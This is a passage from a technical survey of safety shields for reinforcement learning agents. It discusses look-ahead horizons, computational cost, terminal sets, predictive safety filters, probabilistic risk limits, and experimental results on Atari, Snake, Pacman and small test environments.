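Thomas and colleagues use a much shorter limit, H*, the fixed number of steps within which they assume every irrecoverable state leads to harm. Under this assumption, an H*-step test is exact for the deterministic transitions they study. A state passes if some sequence of actions from it stays safe for H* steps, and such a state cannot be irrecoverable. A shield that tests an action must look one transition further, because the H* steps start from the state the action leads to. On the belt, H* is five, so the test from S must cover six transitions.

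For a car, H* corresponds to the time needed to stop, because if braking cannot prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle, the collision will happen within that time. The car in the earlier example stops in 2.5 seconds on a dry road, so a controller that makes ten decisions a second must look 25 steps ahead. On the wet road the car needs four seconds, or 40 steps. Doubling the car's speed doubles the stopping time and the number of steps.

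Other kinds of harm take longer to arrive. An aircraft over the ocean without enough fuel to reach any runway is already in an irrecoverable state, but it may fly for another two hours, which is 72,000 steps at ten decisions a second. A look-ahead just long enough to prevent collisions would not detect this. In some systems, inevitable harm can be arbitrarily far away, so no H* exists and the assumption excludes these systems.

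Designers usually don't know H*, because finding it requires knowing which states are irrecoverable. They can find it by running the elimination passes until the set stops changing, but by then the program has already computed the safe set. H* may not be apparent from a short description of a model either. For example, an unstoppable countdown stored in 40 binary variables can run for about a trillion steps before it causes harm. Thomas and colleagues call H* unknown, and they used a horizon of ten in all their experiments after finding that it worked slightly better than five. Performance is a reasonable basis for choosing a horizon, but it doesn't show that ten exceeds H*.

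The fallback of |S| steps is always valid when harm must be impossible, but it is rarely practical. Miller and colleagues use a similar bound in a proof about deterministic systems. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, it either reaches an unsafe state in fewer than n steps, where n is the number of states, or repeats a state and goes round the same safe loop forever. They use this to choose a penalty large enough to make a learning agent prefer safety to any reward. The penalty is

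r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r_max is the largest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. With their γ of 0.995 and a million states, the penalty would have more than 2,000 digits. In their experiments they replaced n with the maximum length of a run, which was 400 steps in most scenarios and gives a manageable penalty of about 1,500 times r_max.

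With a risk threshold, even |S| steps may be too few. The earlier example, in which a state has an unavoidable accident risk of 0.001 at every step, has only two states. Yet a look-ahead first rejects that state at h = 106 with a threshold of 10 per cent, and at h = 4,603 with a threshold of 99 per cent. In a finite model, some horizon always gives the correct set, because Vₕ eventually exceeds θ at every state where V does. But that horizon depends on the probabilities and on how close V is to θ, so the number of states alone does not determine it.

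### What each extra step costs

The simplest look-ahead tries every sequence of actions. With n actions and deterministic transitions, there are nʰ sequences of length h. An Atari game can have 18 actions, which gives about 1.9 million sequences at h = 5 and 3.6 trillion at h = 10. A computer that checks 100 million sequences a second would finish the shorter search in about 0.02 seconds and the longer one in about ten hours. The number of sequences does not depend on |S|, so the search can work on problems with too many states to list, but only with a short horizon.

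Different sequences of moves often lead to the same state, and a program can save work by examining that state only once for each number of steps remaining. A robot that moves north, south, east or west on an open floor has about a million possible sequences of ten moves, but after d moves it can be on at most (d + 1)² squares. Over all depths d from 0 to 10, the program therefore examines at most 506 combinations of square and depth. Merging duplicate states saves much less work when the state includes a precise position, a clock or a score, because two sequences then rarely end in exactly the same state. Leaving out variables that do not affect safety allows more states to be merged.

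In a deterministic model, the program can also stop and accept as soon as it finds one sequence of h safe steps. At best, this takes h transitions. To reject, it must still rule out every possible sequence.

Rejecting a state can take far more work than accepting it. Suppose each of 18 actions has two possible random outcomes and h is 5. The full tree has 36⁵, or about 60 million, branches. To accept the current state, the program must find one good action at each point and check both its outcomes, which takes as few as 2⁵ = 32 branches. To reject it, the program must find one bad outcome for each of the 18 actions at each point, which takes at least 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, branches unless some of them end early. The check may therefore take longest when the agent is in real danger. If time runs out, treating the state as safe may add false acceptances to those caused by the horizon, while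 treating it as unsafe introduces false rejections.

#### Sampling the tree

In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) give a planning method for problems with too many states to list. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state. From the current state, the method tries each of k actions C times, then does the same from every resulting state, down to depth H. It then works back from the end of the tree, averaging over the C samples for each action and choosing the action with the best average. The running time is proportional to at most (kC)ᴴ, and neither C nor H depends on the number of states. This holds even if an action has infinitely many possible outcomes.

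Kearns and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the computation required must grow exponentially with the horizon. Suppose only one sequence of ten button presses prevents an explosion, and the simulator's output gives no information about which one until the end. A program can then do no better than try sequences until it finds the right one. The constants in Kearns and colleagues' guarantee are also enormous. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted error of 0.1, their formulas give a depth of 101 and about 8.6 trillion samples per action at every point. Practical programs use far fewer samples and give up the guarantee.

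Sampling is also less suitable for checking safety than for maximizing an average reward. A hundred samples of an action will miss a one-in-a-thousand accident about 90 per cent of the time, so a sampled tree can produce false acceptances even when the accident lies within the horizon. Choosing between actions makes the error worse. Suppose two actions each carry a 10 per cent risk and the program samples each ten times. In about 58 per cent of cases, at least one will show no accident, and the program will choose an action that looks safe. A simulator also normally represents one transition model, but a robust test needs the worst case over the whole uncertainty set. This requires either simulating several models or letting the search choose the outcomes.

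### Ending the plan in a safe place

A small change to the test reverses its errors, so that it may wrongly reject a state but never wrongly accepts one. The shield can require a plan to stay safe for h steps and also to end in a terminal set, T. The states in T, like those in square S, are already known to be safe forever, because none of them is unsafe and the agent can always stay inside the set. Let A₀ be T, and let Aₖ₊₁ contain every state that is not unsafe and has an action whose possible successors all lie in Aₖ.

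From any state in Aₕ, the agent can reach T within h steps without meeting an unsafe state and then stay in T forever. Every such state is therefore in the robust safe set, so the test never wrongly accepts a state if the model is correct. It can wrongly reject a safe state, because that state may be more than h steps from T or have no route to it.

A longer horizon can only add states. An agent in T can stay there, so A₀ is contained in A₁. If Aₖ₋₁ is contained in Aₖ, any action that leads into the smaller set also leads into the larger one, so Aₖ is contained in Aₖ₊₁. The two tests therefore enclose the exact answer:

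Aₕ ⊆ robust safe set ⊆ Wₕ

Suppose the belt has an exit at B2 from which the agent can always jump back to S, and let S be the terminal set. The test with h = 1 rejects B1 because one step takes the agent only to B2. The test with h = 2 accepts B1 because the agent can ride to B2 and then jump to S. The table compares the states each test accepts.

| Horizon | Plain look-ahead | Look-ahead that must end on S |
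|---|---|---|
| 0 | S, B1, B2, B3, B4, B5 | S |
| 1 | S, B1, B2, B3, B4 | S, B2 |
| 2 | S, B1, B2, B3 | S, B1, B2 |
| 3 | S, B1, B2 | S, B1, B2 |

At h = 3 the tests agree, which proves that the robust safe set consists of S, B1 and B2. A shield that runs both tests can stop as soon as they give the same answer for the state it is testing. If they disagree, looking ahead to that horizon does not settle whether the state is in the robust safe set.

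They may never agree. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) describes "safe islands", regions where an agent can stay safe but from which it has no safe way out. If T lies outside such an island, a test that requires the agent to reach T rejects the island at every horizon. Roderick and colleagues exclude islands deliberately, because their agent could otherwise get stuck in one and perform badly forever.

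#### Predictive safety filters

Control engineers use terminal sets in predictive safety filters, which check the actions of a learning controller. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter checks each proposed action by searching for a plan that starts with that action, stays within the safety limits and ends in the terminal set. If it finds one, the agent takes the action. If not, the agent falls back on its last successful plan, and the filter recomputes the remaining steps with a horizon that is one step shorter each time. By the time the old plan runs out, the agent is in the terminal set, where a controller designed in advance keeps it safe.

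Unlike the plain look-ahead, the filter therefore guarantees that if a plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility. It fails if reality departs from the model, for instance if a gust is stronger than any the designer allowed for. The agent may then be in a state from which no plan exists. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a mechanism that steers the system back towards states from which a plan exists.

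These filters also avoid enumerating sequences. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), finding a plan is a quadratic program when the motion is linear and the limits are flat surfaces. Standard software solves such problems quickly. For nonlinear motion the problem is non-convex, so a solver may miss a plan that exists and cause a false rejection, which is the safer error. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, Gros and Zanon (2019) allow for uncertainty by following the set of all states the system could be in at each step, instead of a single predicted path. They assume a simple correcting policy, fixed in advance, that stops this set from spreading too far. The plan must keep the whole set within the limits and bring it into a terminal set that remains safe under the same policy.

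The designer still has to supply the terminal set, but *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* notes that it can be small and simple because planning extends the region from which the filter can certify safety. This replaces much of a large advance computation with a smaller one at every step. For a mobile robot, the simplest choice is to require every plan to end at a standstill. That excludes many moving states from which the robot could continue safely, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes less restrictive terminal sets that include such states.

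A filter can enlarge its terminal set as it runs. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) notes that a terminal constraint can restrict which actions the filter accepts, and proposes adding the states from earlier successful plans to the set. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses the same idea and can start from a single resting point. When the planning problem is convex, both methods can also add all the states between those from earlier plans.

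In a finite MDP, a program can store every state it has accepted, together with the states its plan might visit, because the agent has a known way of staying safe from each of them. On a belt whose only exit is at B5, a one-step test at first accepts only S and B5. Once the program has stored B5, it can accept B4, then B3, and so on. Five short tests can replace one long one if the program runs them in the right order. For complicated machines, even a modest terminal set may be hard to find. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes safety for general nonlinear systems with many variables as still an open problem.

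### Testing a single backup policy

Searching for a plan at every step may be too slow, so some shields test only one plan. The designer writes a backup policy, such as braking as hard as possible, and the shield simulates it from the state the proposed action would lead to. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) calls a state recoverable if the backup policy brings the agent safely to rest within N steps. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a recoverable state, and otherwise the backup policy takes over. By induction, an agent that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one. With deterministic transitions and N = 10, each test simulates 11 transitions regardless of the number of actions, compared with trillions for the full Atari search.

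This saving leads to more false rejections, because the shield rejects any state from which its backup policy fails, even if another policy would succeed. If the backup policy can only brake, the shield rejects a state from which the car cannot stop in time but could easily steer round the obstacle. Miller and colleagues give an extreme case by changing one transition in their three-state example. The untrusted controller now leads from the second state back to the first, while the safety controller still leads from the second state to harm. Using the untrusted controller at every step is safe, but a shield that relies on the safety controller never allows it.

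A backup policy can also stop the agent from doing its job. Banerjee and colleagues describe an agent that brakes at an obstacle on the way to its goal and makes no more progress. They replace the backup action with one chosen by a planner, which searches a few steps ahead for the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward that passes only through recoverable states. The computation this search needs grows exponentially with its depth, while a bound on the reward lost during recovery falls exponentially. On 13 test problems, the shield with the planner intervened 76 per cent less often than the ordinary version and earned 29 per cent more reward after training. The original backup policy still determines which states count as recoverable, so the planner makes better use of those states without adding to them.

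### Why short guarantees do not add up

When some risk is unavoidable, a designer may accept a low risk in each short window of time. As in the earlier example, a 1 per cent risk in each of 100 independent windows gives an overall risk of about 63 per cent. The overall risk could be as low as 1 per cent if all the failures had a single cause that was present or absent from the start, such as a faulty brake. But a designer who knows only that the risk is at most 1 per cent from the state where each window begins cannot rule out an overall risk of 63 per cent.

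Keeping the total risk to 1 per cent over 100 windows requires a risk of about 0.01 per cent in each. Showing by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk is below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, compared with about 300 to show that it is below 1 per cent.

Roderick and colleagues make the same distinction for agents that learn by exploring. They warn that an agent with a high probability of being safe at each step will eventually take a dangerous action if it runs for long enough. The argument assumes that the risk per step does not shrink towards zero. If an agent accepted a risk of 0.5 per cent in the first window, 0.25 per cent in the second, and kept halving it, its total risk would never exceed 1 per cent. Roderick and colleagues instead require a single probability of safety to cover the entire run, however long it is. Their agent starts in a set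 of states and actions known to be safe, and leaves it only when it has established that it can return safely.

Each window must also end in a state from which the next one can begin safely, so Hashimoto and colleagues require the agent to stay inside the set itself. To define the largest such set, they start with all the states the designer considers safe and retain only those from which some policy keeps the agent inside that set for N steps with the required probability. They repeat this with each smaller set, and the states that are never removed form the largest set.

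### Safe choices that combine into an unsafe policy

Risk can also build up across choices within a single run, or even across choices the agent would make in different runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) shows that this causes problems even when the shield has a perfect model and can calculate risk over an unlimited horizon.

In one of their examples, an agent makes two decisions and then faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. At each decision it can take a harmless action or one with a 10 per cent risk of its own. If the limit is 20 per cent, taking one risky action is acceptable because the total risk is 19 per cent, but taking both raises it to 27.1 per cent. A shield that checks each decision separately allows both, because either risky action alone is compatible with the limit. To enforce the limit, the shield needs a memory, like the stored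 risk budget described earlier.

Even with memory, a shield cannot always determine whether an agent meets the limit on the probability of harm. In a second example, the limit is 50 per cent, and the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has one button that leads to certain harm and another that is harmless. An agent that would press the harmful button in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would press it in both is certain to cause harm. When the agent reaches for the harmful button in the first room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second. If the shield always blocks the button there, it interferes with an agent that would press the harmful button only in that room and so meets the limit, but if it allows the button in both rooms, it fails to stop an agent that would press it in either.

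Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that can enforce the limit on every agent without interfering with any acceptable agent. This conflict disappears when harm must be impossible, because an action that leads only to states in the safe set is always acceptable, whatever the agent would do elsewhere.

An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible in every situation the shield has not seen. It keeps a running total of the extra risk from the choices it has seen, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, and blocks risky actions when the total exceeds the allowance. It never interferes with an acceptable agent, but in the two-room example it allows both harmful buttons. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about situations it has not seen. It always enforces the limit,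 but in the paper's tests it was hardly more permissive than a shield that tolerated no avoidable risk.

A third kind of shield fixes in advance how the allowance is used, for instance by permitting the harmful button in the first room but not in the second. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of what an agent tried to do. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add recorded choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst agent allowed by the new shield still meets the limit.

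These updates are safe between runs but not during a run, even if every version of the shield is safe on its own. In the example with two rooms, a strict shield could be extended during the run to allow the harmful button in whichever room the agent entered. Either extension would be acceptable alone, but together they would let the agent press the harmful button in both rooms, and harm would then be certain.

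One test modelled a battery-powered device with an agent that ignored safety and had a 47.9 per cent risk of failure. A shield that judged each action separately, by how much it raised the risk, allowed every action and left the risk unchanged, whether the limit was 1, 5 or 20 per cent. At the same limits, the shield built from recorded choices reduced the risk to 1.0, 5.0 and 9.7 per cent, while allowing between 79 and 91 per cent of the agent's choices. A shield that tolerated no avoidable risk allowed 77 per cent. Building shields from records can take a lot of data, but the finished shields could check more than a thousand choices a second on all four test models, the largest of which had 87,000 states.

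All these shields use the exact long-run risk V, which standard software computed in under a second for these models. A shield for a much larger problem might have to use the look-ahead value Vₕ instead. On the original conveyor belt with h = 4, S and B1 both have a look-ahead risk of zero, so stepping onto the belt would add nothing to an optimistic shield's running total, even though it makes harm certain.

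## Tests with an exact simulator or a known model

A shield can fail because its model is wrong or because it looks too few steps ahead, and most experiments mix the two causes. Researchers can separate them by giving the shield the true dynamics, either as an exact simulator or as correct transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call access to the true dynamics a strong assumption, although most shielding methods make it.

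In a deterministic environment, if the labels are right and the agent starts inside the robust safe set, every violation in such a test means that the shield accepted a state it should have rejected. This happens when the harm lies beyond the horizon or the search runs out of time. Where outcomes are random and the designer tolerates some risk, a few violations will also happen within the permitted limit.

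### Replaying Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses the game emulator as the model. A program can save the complete state of the emulated console, try a series of button presses, and then restore the saved state. The shield therefore needs no description of the game's rules, and its predictions are exact.

Before each move, the shield simulates the agent's next h steps. If no unsafe state appears, the agent makes its move. If one appears, the shield backtracks and tries other button presses until it finds h safe steps in a row. Where several first moves would work, it picks the one the agent ranks highest. If no safe sequence exists, the agent makes its original move. In a deterministic game, this last rule sacrifices little safety, because every alternative also leads to a violation within h steps.

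The shield avoids most of the computation by following the agent's own choice first. As long as the agent stays safe, each move adds only a little simulation to what the shield has already done. The shield also stores the unsafe sequences it has found, so it doesn't try them again at the next move. In the worst case, it still has to check all nʰ sequences.

To test the shield, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties, each of which labels certain moments in a game as unsafe. Many forbid losing a life, which a program can detect from the life counter. Others use the score, such as a rule in Boxing against being knocked out, which happens when the opponent lands 100 hits. A third group depends on the screen image, and the researchers warn that these labels took the most work and are the most likely to contain mistakes. The published abstract gives 42 properties and six agents, while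 the full paper has 43 and seven.

Each test ran an agent for five minutes from each of 30 starting states, which the researchers created by letting the game run for different numbers of frames before the agent took over. Everything after that was deterministic, so the 30 runs cover all that can happen in five minutes under these conditions. An agent that passes all of them is proven safe for runs of that length.

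The proof does not cover other sources of randomness. Atari test software can also make the console repeat the agent's previous action at random, often with a probability of 25 per cent. The console would then carry out a plan of five button presses, each different from the one before, without error only 24 per cent of the time. A shield would have to check several outcomes for every press.

The seven agents came from learning methods of the 2010s, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property passed all 30 runs, so the shield had many failures to prevent. All seven agents violated the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only four properties were satisfied by all of them. Most combinations either passed every run or failed every run.

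### Shallow and delayed violations

Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if, whenever a violation occurs, the agent still had a safe strategy at most ten frames earlier. In the game Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, but the player can prevent this by holding fire as late as the last frame before it happens. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, a player who steps out of bounds could have turned back a few frames before. For such properties, the limit H* discussed earlier is at most about ten frames, or a sixth of a second.

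Giacobbe and colleagues tested a five-step shield on two of their agents, one trained with DQN and the other with IQN. With the shield, both satisfied every shallow property in all 30 runs without retraining. The paper reports that three steps were enough to fix the simple violations. On their conference poster, they extend the result to all the agents they tested. The shield also fixed violations of some harder properties that agents had already satisfied in most runs.

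The shield did not help on most of the other properties. DQN had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and IQN had none on 21. In the published abstract, Giacobbe and colleagues count the properties that no agent fully satisfied. The shield reduced that number from 24 to 22, and one of the two it fixed was shallow.

The property "Bowling: no-hit", which forbids missing all the pins, illustrates the failure. The throw that causes the miss happens hundreds of frames earlier, but a shield with a five-step look-ahead detects the problem only when the ball is about to pass the pins. Giacobbe and colleagues found that the computation required grew exponentially with the horizon h, which rules out simply extending it. Many of the extra sequences would differ only in button presses that come too late to matter, and a search that undoes its latest choice first would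 have to try these before reconsidering the throw.

A longer horizon might not fix all of the properties that stayed at zero. Some demand nearly perfect play, such as one that counts every failure to bowl a strike as a violation. Nobody has computed the exact safe sets of these games, so a failure under the shield could mean either that the shield let the agent into an irrecoverable state or that the game started in one.

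The labels can also make harm seem to happen later than it does. If a game lowers the life counter only after the player's death animation, the look-ahead has to cover the animation as well as the time in which the player could have escaped.

### Using the time between decisions

In Bowling, a shield could look much further ahead if it considered a few complete throws instead of every possible button press. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea for agents that make choices only occasionally. In the paper's example, a service robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, and the shield uses the travel time to work out which of the next choices are safe.

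When the robot enters a corridor, the shield computes where the other moving agents could be when the robot reaches the next crossing. From each of those situations, it explores all the agents' possible moves over the next h turns. This produces a small MDP containing only the states reachable in that time, so the shield never builds the full model. For each corridor the robot could take next, standard software computes the probability of a collision within the horizon, assuming the robot makes the safest choices afterwards. If another agent makes a choice before the robot reaches the crossing, the shield can update its results.

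The update can make a large difference. For example, an opponent may be equally likely to turn left or right, and taking the left corridor may carry a 40 per cent risk if the opponent goes left and none if it goes right. The shield gives the left corridor a risk of 20 per cent before the opponent turns, and either 40 per cent or zero afterwards.

The shield then compares each option with the safest one. It allows an option if

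δ × (risk of the option) ≤ (risk of the safest option),

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and a safest option that carries a 2 per cent risk, the shield allows any option with a risk of up to 4 per cent. If one option has no risk at all, the shield blocks every option that has some, unless δ is zero. But if the safest option has a 60 per cent risk, the shield still allows it, because the robot has to do something. The rule therefore keeps the agent close to the best choice available without limiting its total risk.

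The method requires probabilities for the routes the other agents might take. Könighofer and colleagues assume the designer supplies these probabilities, so their shield uses a single transition model and no uncertainty set.

#### Results in the game of Snake

The researchers tested the shield on a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first. A collision can end the game. They timed 200 computations for each setting on a laptop, with horizons (h) from 10 to 29. Up to h = 17, every computation finished within a second. At h = 20, the average was below a second, but the slowest computation took about three seconds. Near h = 30, the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest computations took minutes.

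In the extended version of 2022, Könighofer and colleagues also estimate the size of the small MDP. The number of states grows at most in proportion to

h × l^(n₁ + n₂),

where l is the length of the snakes and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of crossings that each snake can reach within the horizon. With h and l both 15 and three crossings for each snake, this comes to about 171 million. Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 would multiply the estimate by about 11, yet it hardly changed the measured times. The MDPs in the test were therefore probably much smaller than this upper limit. The horizon matters more, because a longer one brings more crossings within reach and so increases the exponent.

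The researchers cite an earlier shield for a similar game that took about six hours to compute in advance, with a horizon of only 10. That game had four opponents and a different map, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much time online shielding saves.

The safety tests used a horizon of 15. During training, the shielded snake never lost a game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while a snake trained and tested without a shield won 54. This comparison does not separate the shield's effect during training from its effect during play.

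The 2022 paper does separate them, using an agent whose reward encouraged it to cut off its opponent and therefore to take risks. Each version of the agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, strict limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, loose limit | 741 | 925 |

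No version of the agent lost through a collision while the shield was on. With the shield off, the agents that had trained behind one did worse than the agent that had trained unprotected, because they had never experienced the consequences of a dangerous move. Penalizing them for every blocked action helped only partly. A look-ahead shield of this kind therefore has to stay in place after training, and the agent has to run the look-ahead computation at every decision.

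A short look-ahead suits Snake because collisions tend to follow soon after the choices that cause them. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points, but acknowledge that an agent may still end up where every option is dangerous. They give no upper limit on computing time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait for the result. A factory robot can usually wait at a crossing, but a snake has to keep moving.

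### What one more step adds

The Snake tests show how computing time depends on the horizon, but they give safety results for only one horizon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) measured both computing time and safety as they increased the look-ahead one step at a time. In their method, the designer writes rules about danger, for example that a car accelerating towards an obstacle crashes with probability 0.9. A program turns the rules into a circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications that calculates how likely each action is to be safe.

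Their shield reweights actions instead of blocking them. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the products to sum to one. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, and these are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the shield changes its chances of choosing them to 75 and 25 per cent.

The test used a version of Pacman in which the agent collects stars and avoids ghosts. Each extra step of look-ahead requires sensors that detect ghosts one square further away. The table shows normalized returns and violations.

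| Steps | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds to compile | Seconds to evaluate | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | – | – |

Looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by 21 per cent and raised the return. A third step reduced violations by another 12 per cent but hardly changed the return. The circuit became about eight or nine times larger with each of these steps, and 45 times larger with the fourth.

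Evaluation takes between 70 and 90 microseconds per unit of circuit size at every horizon, so the slowdown comes almost entirely from the growth of the circuit. Training took 600,000 steps. If each training step needed one evaluation of the four-step circuit, the evaluations alone would take about 190 days, which may explain why the table has no training results for that circuit.

This experiment isolates the effect of the horizon less well than the Atari tests do. The rules describe only part of how the game works, and rescaling the probabilities leaves some chance of a dangerous action even when the shield has detected the danger. The violations that remain at three steps may therefore have causes other than a short look-ahead.

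### When the harm is a hundred steps away

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) covers much longer horizons, varying h from 6 to 200 in five small environments. The shield is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, which are estimated during training. It allows an action if the estimated risk of a violation within h steps is at most 5 per cent. If no action qualifies, it allows only the safest action and those almost as safe. After training, the researchers calculated the exact probability that the final policy would cause a violation and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

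The crossroads environment tests delayed harm directly. The agent chooses between two roads at the start and follows the chosen one for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but may let the agent slip into an unsafe state on the way. In the gravity environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. In the aircraft environment, the agent has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.

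| h | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Aircraft: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 | 8.2% |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 | 8.3% |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 | 8.3% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 | 8.3% |

At the crossroads, every horizon up to 75 gave the same result as having no shield. The shield allowed the dangerous road at h = 75, so it must have estimated the risk over that distance at 5 per cent or less, and most of the danger must lie further along. At h = 100, the next horizon tested, the shield blocked the road and the violations disappeared. The average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12 because the agent had to take the lower-reward road.

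In the gravity environment, safety improved steadily as the horizon grew, but the agent's reward kept falling. One reason is that the 5 per cent limit applies to the whole horizon, so a longer horizon leaves less permitted risk for each step. Another major reason is that the learning shield did not know the true probabilities. At h = 100, the agent earned 19.86 with a shield that had them and only 8.27 with the learning shield, although the shares of unsafe runs were similar (4.5 and 4.0 per cent).

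The horizon made almost no difference in the aircraft environment, because looking further ahead could not make up for a lack of data. Learning how the other plane behaves takes a lot of data, so the shield rarely found an action that met its limit and mostly had to choose among the safest ones available.

For both the aircraft and the crossroads, the proportion of unsafe runs stays level as the horizon grows to h = 75. For the aircraft it remains level up to 200 steps, but at the crossroads a slightly longer look-ahead removes all the violations. A level result is therefore poor evidence that the horizon is long enough. The elimination passes can determine whether it is for the crossroads environment, which has only 202 states, but an Atari game is too large for them.

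None of these experiments counts false acceptances directly, because that would require comparing the look-ahead with the exact safe set of the same problem. The Atari tests show that five steps are too few for many properties, but they don't show how many would be enough. The crossroads test does show how many steps are enough, but only for a delay that its designers built in and in an environment where only the first choice matters. We don't know how often real problems contain such delays.

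A shield that already has a safe set avoids the problem. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) assumes that the designer supplies a controller, built by some other method, that can keep the agent safe from every state in such a set. The shield replaces any action that could lead out of the set, so it remains safe at every look-ahead horizon. The horizon affects only how well the agent performs its task, and a short one could be enough to find the best route in the paper's grid worlds.

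A longer horizon can worsen results when the predictor is learned. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a neural network estimates the danger to a simulated robot on flat and uneven ground. Of the four horizons tested, 25 steps gave the most consistent results. At 50 steps the robot received less reward and, under some disturbances, succeeded less often. Errors in the learned estimates may be part of the reason, since a plain look-ahead with an exact model makes no false rejections at any horizon.

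## Safe sets from an incomplete transition model

Outside a simulator, designers rarely know the true dynamics. They usually estimate the transition model from a record of what happened when an agent took certain actions in certain states. The model may include every state that can follow an action (its successors) but give them the wrong probabilities, or it may omit a successor altogether. More data steadily improves the probabilities, but missing successors are harder to deal with because data alone can never prove that a transition is impossible.

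### Wrong probabilities

In the earlier version of the conveyor belt where every square offers a jump back to S, the risk from B1 is (1 − q)⁵ if each jump succeeds with probability q. A designer who estimates q at 0.5 calculates a risk of 3.1 per cent. If the data are also consistent with a q as low as 0.3, the worst-case risk is 16.8 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, a shield that uses the estimate accepts B1, but a robust shield rejects it.

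If q is 0.5, the robust shield forbids a ride that the designer would have allowed, but if q is 0.3, the other shield exposes the agent to more than three times the permitted risk. The risk rises above 5 per cent when q falls below about 0.451, so the designer needs enough data to tell 0.5 from 0.451. That takes about 620 jumps, if half of them succeed and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to stray from the true one.

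A look-ahead of fewer than five steps gives B1 a risk of zero for every value of q. An accurate risk estimate therefore requires both good data for estimating q and a long enough look-ahead.

### How the error grows with the horizon

The usual measure of error in a transition model is the L1 distance. For one state and action, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all the successors. If the model's estimate of q, the probability of success, is 0.5 and the true value is 0.3, the estimate is 0.2 too high for success and 0.2 too low for failure, so the L1 error is 0.4. Half of this, 0.2, is the amount of probability on the wrong outcome in the model.

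Now suppose the L1 error is at most β for every state and action. In a single step, the model misplaces at most β/2 of the probability. At worst, it takes all of this from an outcome that leads to certain harm and gives it to a harmless one, which changes the risk by β/2. The calculation also uses the risks of the next states, which contain whatever error has built up over the remaining h − 1 steps. Averaging over next states cannot increase that error, and neither can choosing the best action. Each step of look-ahead therefore adds at most β/2:

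|estimated h-step risk − true h-step risk| ≤ hβ/2.

The size of β depends on the amount of data. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, use the formula

β = √[(2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)],

where n is the number of recorded outcomes for a state and action, k is the number of possible successors, and R is the number of state-action pairs, which they call rows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every row is within β of the truth. The table applies the formula to a model with three successors per row, 200 rows and 95 per cent confidence.

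| Samples per row | β | Error bound, 10 steps | Error bound, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.142 | 0.71 | above 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.22 | above 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0045 | 0.022 | 0.22 |

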